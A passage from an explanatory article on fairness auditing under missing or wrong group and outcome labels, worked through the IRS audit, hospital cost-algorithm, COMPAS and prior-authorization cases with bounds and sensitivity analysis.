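The gap changed direction when the rule targeted all unreported tax instead of overclaimed credits. Black claimants more often made errors about which children they could claim, and these errors lead to large overclaims. The largest total underreporting usually involved business income and was disproportionately by non-Black taxpayers. The main IRS programme for auditing EITC claimants looks for overclaimed credits, so the researchers concluded that this focus was an important cause of the gap.

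Prediction errors may also contribute. The gap was about 60% larger when the simulation used predicted overclaims than when it used actual ones. Birth records, which the IRS uses to check claims for children, were more likely to lack the father's identity when the taxpayer was Black.

In the simulation, targeting predicted total underreporting would also have found more unpaid tax, $4.1 billion a year compared with $2.3 billion when targeting predicted overclaims. But the audits would have cost $134 million instead of $13 million.

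The simulated rates are weighted estimates, and the slope gave similar patterns. But covariance signs that hold for actual IRS audits may not hold for a different selection rule, so the simulated figures are less well supported than the bounds on the actual gap.

### Choosing how much to assume

Stronger assumptions give a narrower range, but if they are wrong, that range is more likely to exclude the true gap. The table shows this for the two neighbourhoods, where the true gap is 10 points.

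| What the auditor assumes | Possible gap | Contains the true gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and has no neighbourhood data | −100 to 100 | Yes |
| Nothing, but has neighbourhood data | −14 to 94 | Yes |
| Members of A do no better than their neighbours | −14 to 18.4 | Yes |
| Neighbours' approval rates differ by at most 10 points | 10 to 26.8 | Yes, at the limit |
| The two covariances share a sign | 18.4 to 94 | No |
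| Neighbours have equal approval rates | 18.4 | No |

Kallus and colleagues argue that any single estimate is spurious when the data are consistent with many values, and that a wide range is a useful warning. But the ends of an assumption-free range can require very unlikely behaviour. For the gap to be 94 points, the lender would have to approve 97 of the 100 applicants from A and only 3 of the 100 from B, including none of B's 70 applicants in the low-income neighbourhood. An auditor who considers this impossible should state the assumption that excludes it and give the range with and without that assumption.

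One way to do this is to ask how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. The formula for the weighted estimate can be rearranged as

true gap = weighted estimate + (1 − Var(q)/Var(M)) × d,

where d is the average difference in decision rates between members and non-members with the same inferred probability. The average gives more weight to people whose group is harder to infer. For the lender, Var(M) is 0.25, so the true gap is 18.4 + 0.84d. The gap would favour A unless members of A did at least 22 points worse than their neighbours. An auditor could then look for evidence on whether a difference that large is plausible.

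For the tax study, the same calculation gives a true gap of roughly 0.81 + 0.40d percentage points. The gap would be zero only if the IRS audited Black taxpayers about 2 points less often than other taxpayers with the same inferred probability, but it audited only about half a percent of all taxpayers. In the matched North Carolina records, it audited Black taxpayers more often than others with the same inferred probability. The direction of the gap is therefore much more credible than the assumption-free bounds alone suggest.

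Covariance bounds would help the health plan much less. To check the signs for TPR, the auditor would need true group labels for ill members, and a random sample of 50 would include too few from group B to establish either sign reliably.

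## Checking outcome labels that are wrong or missing

The methods for missing group labels assume that the outcome records are correct, but those records can be unreliable too. A doctor may mistakenly record a healthy member of the health plan as ill. An accurate record may measure something other than the outcome being audited, such as arrests instead of crimes. Past decisions can also leave some outcomes unobserved, which is called the selective labels problem.

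| Problem | Example | Result of rechecking the records | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken record | A well member has a diagnosis of serious illness | The mistake comes to light | Relabel a sample |
| Stand-in outcome | Arrest for crime, cost for illness | The record is accurate | Compare with another measure, or run a sensitivity analysis |
| Outcome never observed | Repayment by a refused applicant | There is no record | Random decisions, reweighting or bounds |

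### When cost stands in for illness

The best-known case of a misleading stand-in is an algorithm that American hospitals use to choose patients for extra care, such as visits from specialist nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital. The algorithm is supposed to find people with complex health needs, but it predicts each patient's medical costs for the coming year.

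An audit that used cost as the outcome would have found little wrong, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically considered patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure.

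The two results are compatible because care for Black patients costs $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers to care, mistrust and doctors' behaviour reduce spending on Black patients. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

To estimate the effect on admissions to the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models on the same data, changing only the outcome each model predicted.

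| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black share of its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three were reasonable choices, and each model predicted the other outcomes fairly well. Yet the Black share of the highest-risk group almost doubled from the first model to the last. An auditor who suspects that an outcome label is a stand-in can repeat the audit with a second outcome. If the conclusion changes, the auditor has to decide which outcome is closer to the system's purpose. The second outcome may have its own faults. A count of chronic conditions, for example, depends on patients seeing a doctor who diagnoses them.

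The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the predicted outcome to a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum had developed the algorithm. They asked the company to prove that the algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. In the letter, they called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*.

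### Why rarity magnifies label error

Mistaken records distort an audit far more when the outcome is rare. Suppose the health plan's records wrongly list 1% of well members as ill, regardless of group or the model's decision. With 9,800 well members and 200 ill ones, this adds 98 false cases, so about a third of the recorded cases are false.

The model flags only 5% of well members, so most of the false cases look like patients it missed. In general, if w is the share of a group's recorded positives that are false,

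recorded TPR = (1 − w) × true TPR + w × FPR.

Group A's TPR falls from 80% to 55.3% and group B's from 60% to 41.9%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 13.4. The same 1% error would barely change either TPR if illness were common.

| Base rate in both groups | False share of recorded positives | Measured TPR gap (true gap 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 19.8 |
| 10% | 8% | 18.3 |
| 2% | 33% | 13.4 |
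| 0.5% | 67% | 6.7 |

Recording ill members as healthy has a different effect. If the records omit a random 1% of ill members, two people on average, TPR stays the same because the remaining cases are still representative. But if the omissions are not random, they can hide a gap between groups. Suppose 10 of the 16 ill members of group B whom the model missed never saw a doctor and so are recorded as healthy. Group B then has only 30 recorded positives, of whom the model flagged 24, so its TPR appears to be 80%, the same as group A's.

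### How much error would change the conclusion?

Errors that affect one group more than the other can also reverse the gap. If 1% of well members are recorded as ill in group A only, A's measured TPR is 55.3% and B's is still 60%, so the measured gap is −4.7 points. The table shows the measured gap for other combinations.

| Well members of A recorded as ill | None of B | 0.5% of B | 1% of B |
|---|---|---|---|
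| None | 20.0 | 30.8 | 38.1 |
| 0.5% | 5.2 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| 1% | −4.7 | 6.2 | 13.4 |

An auditor seldom knows these error rates, but can ask how large they would have to be to change the conclusion. This is a *sensitivity analysis*. To find the error rate e in group A alone that would hide the whole gap, the auditor sets A's recorded TPR equal to B's:

(128 + 392e) / (160 + 7,840e) = 0.60.

Solving gives e = 0.74%, so about 58 false records among the 7,840 members of A who are well would be enough to make a 20-point gap appear to be zero.

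In a real audit, the auditor starts from the recorded figures and works back to the true ones. Suppose the plan's recorded TPRs are 80% and 60%, but some of group B's 40 recorded cases might be false. If k of them are false, and the model flagged 5% of those k, B's true TPR is (24 − 0.05k) / (40 − k). This equals 80% when k is about 10.7, so the entire recorded gap could be due to 11 false diagnoses in group B, about one for every 180 well members.

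The auditor then needs evidence on whether errors of that size are plausible. Diagnoses confirmed by biopsy may include almost no false positives, whereas diagnoses taken from billing codes may include many. If a plausible amount of error would reverse the finding, the auditor should check the records before reporting the direction of the disparity.

### Crimes that do not lead to arrest

Sensitivity analysis is especially useful for criminal justice, where no record contains the true outcome. Surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, but Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. Limited evidence suggests that racial differences in enforcement are much smaller for violent crime. Fogliato and colleagues therefore examined how an audit of COMPAS would change if some reoffenders had not been arrested.

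To keep the analysis simple, the paper assumes that everyone arrested had reoffended and that only the white group included reoffenders who were not arrested. The second assumption can also be read as describing how many more reoffenders escape arrest in the white group than in the Black group. The paper's supplement removes this assumption.

If a group contains h hidden reoffenders, their effect depends on how many of them the model flagged. The extreme cases are none and all, which give these bounds as long as h is no larger than FP or TN:

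TP / (TP + FN + h) ≤ true TPR ≤ (TP + h) / (TP + FN + h)

(FP − h) / (FP + TN − h) ≤ true FPR ≤ FP / (FP + TN − h)

TP / (TP + FP) ≤ true PPV ≤ (TP + h) / (TP + FP).

In the COMPAS data, 39% of white defendants and 51% of Black defendants were rearrested. If the two groups reoffended equally often, 12% of white defendants would have reoffended without being rearrested. The recorded TPR for white defendants is 52% and the recorded FPR is 23%, but with that many missed reoffenders, the true TPR could be anywhere from 40% to 63%, and the true FPR from 4% to 29%.

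Different rearrest rates can explain COMPAS's unequal error rates, but Fogliato and colleagues show that the gaps could grow if the groups truly reoffended equally often. At the threshold ProPublica used, no assumption about who reoffended without being rearrested would equalise both error rates across the groups.

This is because the true gaps depend on the share of hidden reoffenders whom COMPAS flagged. Recorded TPR and FPR are both higher for Black defendants, so the gaps narrow only if the true rates for white defendants are higher than the recorded ones. Their true TPR is higher only if COMPAS flagged more than 52% of the hidden reoffenders, the rate for recorded reoffenders. Their true FPR is higher only if it flagged fewer than 23% of them. These conditions cannot both hold, and if the share is between 23% and 52%, both true gaps are wider than the recorded ones.

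A finding of fairness can be equally fragile. Northpointe's defenders had shown that COMPAS was calibrated by race when rearrest was the outcome. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that the calibration test could fail if 4% of white defendants had reoffended without being rearrested. If 7% had, it might fail wherever those defendants were in the score range. When the test used the ten score levels separately, 20 hidden reoffenders at level 8 were enough to make it fail.

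Errors in outcome labels can also account for apparent unfairness. A score built from Pennsylvania sentencing data appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. It would be calibrated if 1,001 of the 31,607 white offenders in the test had reoffended without being caught, which would be only 6.9% of all white reoffenders.

These bounds are worst cases because the calculation gives hidden reoffenders whichever scores would change the result most. An assumption about who escapes arrest can narrow the bounds considerably. If everyone in a group who reoffends is equally likely to escape arrest, recorded reoffenders are a random sample of all reoffenders, and the recorded TPR is correct. But police may watch people with long records more closely, and COMPAS may also give those people high scores. Hidden reoffenders would then mostly have low scores, and the true TPR for white defendants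 would be lower than the recorded one.

### Bounds for several problems at once

Fogliato and colleagues derived their formulas by hand for one type of error. Fawkes and colleagues automated the process so that an auditor can combine different problems and assumptions:

1. Draw a causal diagram of how the recorded data differ from the data the audit should use.
2. Choose a number that measures the size of each problem, such as the share of outcomes that are wrong.
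3. Have a computer search for the lowest and highest values of the metric consistent with the records, the diagram and that number.

The auditor repeats the third step for larger and larger problems until the range is too wide to be useful. On COMPAS, the method reproduced the bounds that Fogliato and colleagues calculated.

Besides wrong or missing data, the method covers *background policies*, which are other actions by the firm that affect the outcome. For example, a bank may use one model to approve loans and another to set interest rates. If the second model charges group B higher rates, members of B will find it harder to repay. The bank's data will show a higher default rate in B, partly because of the bank's own pricing, and even complete and accurate outcome data would not reveal this problem.

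Fawkes and colleagues trained three types of model on 14 standard data sets to satisfy various fairness criteria, then calculated how unfair each model could be if the data were slightly wrong. Even small amounts of error often made the original result uninformative. When they allowed up to 5% of outcomes to be wrong and up to 5% of people to be missing from the UCI Adult income data, the upper bound on one model's unfairness in equalized odds reached its maximum possible value.

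Criteria based on true and false positive rates were more fragile than demographic parity but less fragile than predictive parity. Demographic parity is robust to wrong outcome labels only because it doesn't use outcome labels, so it can't show whether the model misses ill people more often in group B. People missing from the data can still affect demographic parity.

The order of the other metrics may also differ when outcomes are rare. Suppose up to 20 of the 2,000 outcome records in the health plan's group B are wrong, and the auditor does not know which ones.

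| Metric for group B | Recorded value | Possible true values |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| FPR | 5.0% | 4.0% to 6.0% |
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 93.3% to 95.3% |
| PPV | 19.7% | 3.3% to 36.1% |
| TPR | 60% | 20% to 100% |

Here TPR is much more sensitive to label errors than PPV because group B has 122 flagged members but only 40 recorded positives. TPR is highest if all 16 patients counted as missed were really well, and lowest if 20 of the 24 patients counted as true positives were really well.

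Such extremes are unlikely, and Fawkes and colleagues say auditors must add assumptions about the particular case to get useful bounds. They also warn that unrealistic assumptions can give a false sense of security. They advise starting with few assumptions, so that the auditor can see which added assumptions produce the conclusion.

### Training and auditing with the same wrong labels

Wrong labels are hardest to notice when a developer trains and tests a model on the same kind of data. *A Probabilistic Approach to Fairness under Label Bias* (Anchlia and Choi, 2023) gives an invented example with 100 people in each group.

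| Group | True positives and missed cases, by true outcome | True TPR | True positives and missed cases, by recorded outcome | Recorded TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 and 10 | 75% | 35 and 20 | 64% |
| 0 | 30 and 10 | 75% | 20 and 20 | 50% |

The model treats the groups equally, but the records show a 14-point gap. Group 0 has the correct number of recorded positives, 40, but the records omit 10 real positives that the model flagged and include 10 false ones that it did not flag. Checking a group's total against an outside source, such as a survey of how common a disease is, would therefore not reveal the problem.

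Anchlia and Choi also trained models on simulated data for which they knew the true outcomes. A model trained on the correct labels was 72% accurate but appeared 61% accurate when tested against biased labels. A model trained on the biased labels was 61% accurate but appeared 64% accurate on the same test. A developer relying on the recorded outcomes would have chosen the worse model. The biased test labels also made the better model's TPR gap look like 4 points when it was 20.

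Their remedy is to estimate the probability that each person's true label is positive and use it in place of the recorded label. This raised the estimated gap from 4 points to about 17. However, the method assumes that the true outcome is equally common in both groups. This could be reasonable for some measures of merit, but many diseases are more common in some groups than in others. On COMPAS, the inferred labels matched the recorded ones for 98% of people, but this doesn't show that either set is correct.

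Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, studied how biased labels affect the model itself. They used seven data sets, including two of medical images. In the training data, they changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative, removed some of its members, or varied how easily other features revealed group membership. They left the test data unchanged. Removing members of the group caused less discrimination than the fairness literature usually suggests, while biased labels combined with features that reveal group membership could be far more harmful. Collecting more records from a small group may therefore do little to reduce discrimination if its outcome labels are biased. An auditor would also find this discrimination harder to detect than the researchers did, because the test labels would usually contain the same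 bias.

### When past decisions determine which outcomes are known

Selective labels can hide most of a gap between groups. Suppose the health plan can detect the illness only with a medical test. It tests every flagged member, but only half of the unflagged members of group A and a quarter of those in group B.

| Group | Ill and flagged, all tested | Ill and missed, tested | Ill and missed, not tested | TPR among those tested | True TPR |
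|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 128 | 16 | 16 | 88.9% | 80% |
| B | 24 | 4 | 12 | 85.7% | 60% |

The gap among tested members is only 3.2 points, because the plan has overlooked more of B's missed patients.

The most reliable remedy is to make some decisions at random. The plan could test every flagged member and a random 10% of the others, then give each tested unflagged member a weight of ten. A lender could approve a few randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally refuse, and the IRS already audits some taxpayers at random for research. The results do not depend on assumptions about the people whose outcomes are missing, but the lender must accept more defaults, and a court could hardly release or jail people at random. Rare outcomes also make the estimates noisy. A random 10% of group B's unflagged members would include 1.6 ill people on average. Nearly one such sample in five would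 include none, and B's TPR would then appear to be 100%.

*Reweighting* relies on the testing already done. If the plan knows that it tested a quarter of group B's unflagged members, it can count each of the 4 missed patients it found four times. This gives 16 missed patients and the correct TPR of 60%. The method works only if ill and well members with the same recorded characteristics were equally likely to be tested, but people with symptoms are more likely to ask for a test. If the tested quarter included half of B's missed patients, the plan would count 8 cases as 32 and estimate B's TPR at 43%. Reweighting also fails for any type of person the plan never tests, because there are no results to weight.

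An auditor who can't defend either approach can calculate bounds. Without any assumptions, every untested member might be ill, so group B's TPR could be anywhere from about 2% to 86%. If the auditor assumes only that untested members are no more likely to be ill than tested, unflagged members of the same group, group B has at most 12 more missed patients and group A at most 16. The TPR is then between 80% and 88.9% for A and between 60% and 85.7% for B, so A's TPR minus B's is between −5.7 and 28.9 points. The assumption narrows the bounds a great deal, but not enough to establish which group has the higher TPR.

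The auditor must also decide whose outcomes should count. Fawkes and colleagues point out that a firm known for rejecting women may receive few applications from them. An audit of its applicants could find equal treatment even though the firm's past decisions discouraged many qualified women from applying.

### Using unlabelled data to correct for selection

De Paolis Kaluza, Tholeti and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Fairness Metrics Accurate?*, propose a method for auditors who have outcomes for an unrepresentative sample of people and a representative sample without outcomes. The method assumes that positives and negatives each consist of several subtypes, and that selection into the labelled data can change how common each subtype is but not the distribution of features within a subtype.

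Suppose 40 members of group B are ill. Twenty have a slow-developing illness, and the model flagged 18 of them. The other 20 have a sudden illness, and the model flagged 6 of them, so B's true TPR is 60%. The labelled data contain all 20 slow cases but only 5 of the sudden ones. On average, the model flagged 19.5 of these 25 people, so B's TPR appears to be 78%. If the auditor could tell from the unlabelled data that the two subtypes are equally common, they could count each labelled sudden case four times, which would bring the estimate back to 60%.

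In practice, nobody tells the auditor what the subtypes are. The method has three steps:

1. Fit a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters to the characteristics of people in both data sets, with separate clusters for positives and negatives.
2. Estimate how common each cluster is in the labelled data and in each group of the unlabelled data.
3. Give more weight to labelled people from clusters that the labelled data underrepresent, then compute TPR, FPR or PPV with those weights.

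One version needs group labels only in the unlabelled data. It estimates each group's TPR from all the labelled positives, giving more weight to those who resemble that group's positives. This version was also more stable when the labelled data contained few members of the smaller group.

In simulations with strong selection, uncorrected gaps were wrong by as much as 25 to 40 points on average, while the corrected ones were much closer to the truth. The method of Ji and colleagues, designed for labelled data that are scarce but representative, also did worse when selection was strong. However, the correction assumes that the data form bell-shaped clusters, as the simulated data did, and the researchers supplied the number of clusters. Real data may not fit this assumption as well.

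De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues also applied the method to MutPred2, a tool that predicts whether a genetic variant causes disease. The labelled variants came from a clinical database that overrepresents well-studied genes and often omits patients' ancestry. The unlabelled ones were 851,704 variants from the general population, each observed in only one ancestry group. The largest estimated TPR gap was 1.1 points, between variants found in Europeans and those found in people of African ancestry. The researchers had no true labels for a representative sample, so they could not check how accurate that estimate was.

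For the health plan, the main difficulty would be finding the clusters with only 40 positives in group B.

### Relabelling a sample

Where a more reliable source exists, such as a full medical file, the auditor can check some of the records against it. When outcomes are rare, false positives are much easier to find than real positives that the records missed. In the case where 58 false positives in group A conceal the whole gap, the group has 218 recorded positives, of which 27% are false. A reviewer who checked 50 of these would find about 13 mistakes, and could feasibly check all 218. A random sample of 50 from all of group A would usually contain no false positives.

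Hidden positives are far outnumbered by true negatives. In the earlier example, the records list 10 ill members of group B as healthy, and the model flagged none of them. They are among 1,872 unflagged people with no recorded illness. A random sample of 200 would include about one of them on average, and about a third of such samples would include none. Oversampling members with abnormal blood tests, for instance, and then reweighting the results can help here too.

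The reviewers shouldn't see the model's decision or the person's group. Otherwise, they might look harder for illness in flagged members, and their mistakes would then be related to the decisions being audited. Relabelling also can't fix a stand-in outcome. Reviewers could confirm every arrest in the COMPAS data without learning anything about crimes that never led to one. Fogliato and colleagues instead suggest narrowing the bounds with studies of self-reported offending and wrongful convictions.

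Some methods direct reviewers to the most suspicious labels. Adebayo and colleagues, whose experiments showed that label errors affect small groups most, also estimate how much each training label influences the model's disparity between groups, so reviewers can start with the most influential labels. This helps improve training data but is risky when the goal is to measure a gap. If the auditor corrects only labels that make the model look unfair, the measured gap will shrink whether or not the model is fair. An auditor who uses such a search should also relabel a random sample and estimate error rates from that sample alone.

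## Combining the errors and stating the finding

Real records often contain both wrong group labels and wrong outcome labels. Suppose the health plan's doctors wrongly record 1% of healthy members in each group as ill, and its registration system then puts a random 10% of each group in the other group.

| Recorded group | Recorded as ill | Of whom flagged | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 220.5 | 121.2 | 55.0% |
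| B | 77.5 | 35.7 | 46.0% |

The measured gap is 8.9 points, less than half the true gap of 20 points. Each error alone would shrink the gap by about a third. Only 36 of the 77.5 people in the second row are ill members of group B. Another 16 are ill members of group A, and about 25 are well.

The 95% interval runs from −4.0 to 21.8 points, so an auditor who ignored label error would report no significant gap. In a plan ten times as large, the interval would run from 4.9 to 13.0 and exclude the true gap. The errors also make group B's data look more plentiful than they are, with 77 recorded positives instead of 40.

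### The order of correction

An auditor who knows both error rates can undo the errors in two steps:

1. Invert the misclassification matrix for the group labels. This gives 238.4 recorded cases in A and 59.6 in B, of which the model flagged 131.9 and 25.0.
2. Remove the false diagnoses in each group, using true cases = (recorded cases − 1% of the group) / 0.99. For B this gives (59.6 − 20) / 0.99 = 40. The same formula, applied to B's 122 flagged members, gives 24 true positives.

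The steps also work in the opposite order here because the error rates are the same in both groups, but the order can matter if the rates differ. *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* (Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual rule in epidemiology, which is to undo errors in the reverse of the order they occurred.

Suppose the doctors make false diagnoses only in group A, and the registration system then mixes the groups, so the measured gap is −2.7 points. Unmixing the groups first and then removing A's false diagnoses restores the gap of 20 points. Removing 1% from *recorded* group A first gives 31.7 points, because some of the false diagnoses are now in recorded group B. When the order is unclear, *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* recommends trying several orders or correcting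 all the errors at once.

### How uncertainty accumulates

Each correction widens the interval. The standard error of the gap is 8.4 points with correct labels, 11.1 after correcting for the group swap alone, and about 15.6 after correcting for both errors. The corrected gap is 20 points, but its 95% interval runs from −10.6 to 50.6. The plan would need about 3.5 times as many members to recover the lost precision.

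That interval treats the error rates as exact. If the auditor had checked the files of 1,000 well members and found 10 false diagnoses, the 95% interval for that error rate would run from 0.5% to 1.8%. At 0.5%, the corrected gap would be 16 points. An error rate above about 1.4% would put group A's corrected TPR over 100%, so the top of the 0.5% to 1.8% range does not fit the records.

Wijesuriya and colleagues include this uncertainty by drawing error rates at random from a plausible distribution and using them to correct resampled data. They repeat this many times, as in the dual bootstrap.

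### Linked errors

Label errors are *dependent* if people with one wrong label are more likely to have the other wrong too. *Bias due to differential and non-differential disease- and exposure misclassification* gives the example of two variables taken from medical records when some patients' records contain little information.

Suppose 30% of the health plan's falsely diagnosed members are also recorded in the wrong group, instead of 10%, while the overall error rates stay the same. The measured gap is then 17.2 points, which is close to the truth by accident. An auditor who uses the right error rates but treats the two errors as unrelated gets a corrected gap of 42.6 points.

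Penning de Vries, van Smeden and Groenwold (2020), in *A weighting method for simultaneous adjustment for confounding and joint exposure-outcome misclassifications*, show the same problem with data on 33,007 heart-attack patients. They calculated the odds ratio of another heart attack for patients who took statins compared with those who did not, where a ratio below 1 means lower odds with statins. They then introduced linked errors into the data on statin use and further heart attacks.

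| Analysis | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Correct data | 0.573 |
| Both variables wrong, no correction for the errors | 1.120 |
| Correction for outcome errors only | 0.934 |
| Joint correction | 0.573 |

The joint correction used a validation sample in which about 30% of patients had correct values for both variables. If each patient had a correct value for only one, the method would need further assumptions. In simulations, the correction worked well in large samples but could be considerably biased with 1,000 people, and rare outcomes seemed to make it less accurate.

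Correcting for only one of several errors can be worse than correcting for none. In a simulation based on a study of breastfeeding and asthma, Wijesuriya and colleagues combined errors in both variables with missing data and other biases. Correcting for all of these together left a bias of less than 10%, compared with about 53% without any correction. Correcting only the asthma records gave an effect in the wrong direction. In the real study, however, the separate and joint corrections gave similar results.

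An auditor who does not have enough data for a joint correction can use bounds instead. *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds* (Smith, Mathur and VanderWeele, 2020) derives a limit on the total bias from measurement error, selection and unmeasured causes.

### Experiments with noise in both labels

In *Analysis of Performance and Fairness of Classification Algorithms*, Vargas and Delgadillo (2026) randomly flipped up to 40% of the group labels, the outcome labels or both in four data sets. They trained three types of model and measured unfairness as the average of the absolute TPR and FPR gaps. Noise in both labels had much the same effect as noise in the outcome labels alone. Accuracy usually fell as noise increased, but measured unfairness tended to stay flat or fall. They warn that an audit of noisy data may therefore find a model fair when it is not.

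The noise affected both training and test data, so the experiment cannot separate changes in the models from errors in measurement. The flips were independent, and the less common outcome made up at least a quarter of every data set. Linked errors or a base rate of 2% could have produced very different results.

*Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (2021) examines the worst case, in which an adversary can replace a fraction of the training records. It proves that some unfairness is then unavoidable under any learning method, and that the unavoidable amount is inversely proportional to the smaller group's share of the population.

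### Turning an interval into a finding

An auditor can conclude that a gap is acceptably small only if the whole interval lies within a tolerance chosen in advance. The table uses a tolerance of 5 points in either direction. An interval that includes zero does not show that two groups are treated equally.

| 95% interval for the gap | Different from zero? | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to 3 | Not shown | Within tolerance |
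| 1 to 4 | Yes | A gap exists, but within tolerance |
| 1 to 15 | Yes | A gap exists, but may or may not exceed tolerance |
| 7 to 20 | Yes | Exceeds tolerance |
| −4.0 to 21.8 (the health plan's records) | Not shown | Unresolved |

Showing that a gap is small takes far more data than failing to find one. Even with perfect labels and a true TPR of 76% in both groups, the health plan would need about 240,000 members to have an 80% chance of getting an interval for the TPR gap that lies entirely within 5 percentage points of zero.

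### Certifying a violation or screening for one

*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* distinguishes two aims that need different tests. *Violation certification* supports a formal accusation, so it limits the chance of wrongly declaring that a gap exceeds the tolerance. *Sensitivity screening* gives an early warning, so it allows more false alarms to miss fewer violations.

The certification test finds the gap within the tolerance that best fits the data, then compares its fit with that of the best-fitting gap of any size in the suspected direction. The test sets the false-alarm rate at 5% for a true gap exactly equal to the tolerance, where a false alarm is most likely. For smaller gaps, the rate approaches zero as the amount of data grows.

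With the paper's settings, the more sensitive of the two screening tests has a false-alarm rate of about 13% for a group exactly at the tolerance. In one simulation with 1,000 people split across 26 groups, half the groups exceeded the tolerance by a fixed amount. Screening found 58% of the violations and certification found 19%, but on average 16% of the groups flagged by screening were false alarms, compared with 4% for certification.

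Part of the screening statistic compares random halves of the same group, which provides no information about the gap. In large samples, a group with no gap therefore triggers an alarm about 5% of the time, as does a group just inside the tolerance. An auditor should treat a screening alarm as a reason to investigate, not as a finding.

In the COMPAS data, the certification test gave a 90% lower bound of 2.51 points on how much higher PPV was for Black defendants than for white defendants. That certifies a violation at a tolerance of 1 point but not at 3. However, the calculation treats the white PPV as exact. In ProPublica's published counts, 1,369 of 2,174 flagged Black defendants and 505 of 854 flagged white defendants reoffended. Allowing for sampling error in both rates lowers the 90% bound to about 1.3 points. At the 95% level, the bound is about 0.6 points, which is too low to certify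 a violation at a tolerance of 1 point.

With correct labels, the health plan's one-sided 95% lower bound is 6.2 points, enough to certify a violation at a tolerance of 5 points if the auditor had named group B in advance as the group at risk. Allowing for both label errors lowers the bound to −1.9 points, which is too low to certify a violation. The framework does not cover missing group labels, which its developers leave to future work.

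### When a gap warrants action

An organisation that finds a violation still has to decide how to respond. Fan and Wang propose four responses: mitigate, collect more data, monitor or take no action. Under their rule, the choice depends on the size of the gap, the probability that the gap exceeds a threshold for action, the width of the gap's interval and the number of positives in the smaller group. The drawbacks of acting and of waiting determine how much evidence the rule requires.

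In 38 audits of benchmark data, a rule based only on the size of the gap recommended mitigation 32 times. Fan and Wang's rule recommended mitigation in 8 of those 32 cases, data collection in 20 and monitoring in 4. In simulations, it cut false alarms from 37% to 4% and missed bias from 16% to 5%. The average loss from decisions fell by only 19%.

The rule did worst in the setting where gaps large enough to require action were rare. It had been calibrated in another setting and waited too long for evidence, so its loss was 54.5% higher than that of the best rule there. Fan and Wang suggest pooling data or acting as a precaution when delay could cause serious harm. For the health plan, waiting another year would mean missing more patients.

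Their rule also assumes the labels are correct. In a plan ten times as large with both label errors, group B would have hundreds of recorded positives and the interval around 8.9 points would be narrow, so the rule would classify a badly understated gap as well supported.

### A real audit of prior authorization

American health insurers check that some treatments are medically necessary before paying for them, a process called *prior authorization*. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) audited their own company's system, which either recommends approval or sends the request to a human reviewer. They compared its recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases and set a tolerance of 5 percentage points for differences in error rates.

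| Groups compared | Cases with known group | Error rates | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, men | 6,505 | 5.8%, 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 |
| Ages 22–50, over 50 | 6,786 | 5.8%, 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 |
| Lower, higher socioeconomic status (by insurance type) | 1,929 | 5.9%, 5.7% | −2.6 to 2.8 |
| Non-white, white | 920 | 6.7%, 7.3% | −4.8 to 3.7 |

All four intervals lie within the tolerance. But when Selvaraj and colleagues adjusted for the medical guideline and one other characteristic, all three versions of the racial interval extended beyond the tolerance. They calculated only a 51% chance of detecting a 5-point racial difference and called the result inconclusive. They were right, because the comparison rests on about 11 errors among 164 non-white patients.

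The findings for the other groups depend on a generous tolerance. With error rates near 6%, a 5-point difference would mean the system made almost twice as many errors for one group as for another. The intervals for sex and age support a stricter limit of 2 points.

The metric also combines 230 wrongful approvals with 203 unnecessary escalations, which delay care that a nurse would have approved. As with accuracy, opposite differences between groups in the two kinds of error could cancel out. The audit does not report each kind separately by group.

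Race was missing for 87% of cases, and the racial comparison excluded them. The published figures imply an error rate of about 7.2% where race was known and 5.9% where it was missing, a difference that chance could explain. But comparing these overall rates cannot show whether the racial gap is the same in both sets of cases. The company could learn more by obtaining race for all 433 errors and a random sample of the correct decisions.

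The audit used the nurses' decisions as outcome labels, so if the nurses and the system both escalated one group's requests too readily, it would count those escalations as correct. Selvaraj and colleagues acknowledge that the nurses may be biased, but they give no error rate for the nurses' decisions or for the group labels, which they extracted from clinical notes.

### What a defensible finding contains

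A reader should be able to recalculate the result and see which mistakes could change it. The finding for the health plan's faulty records could look like this.

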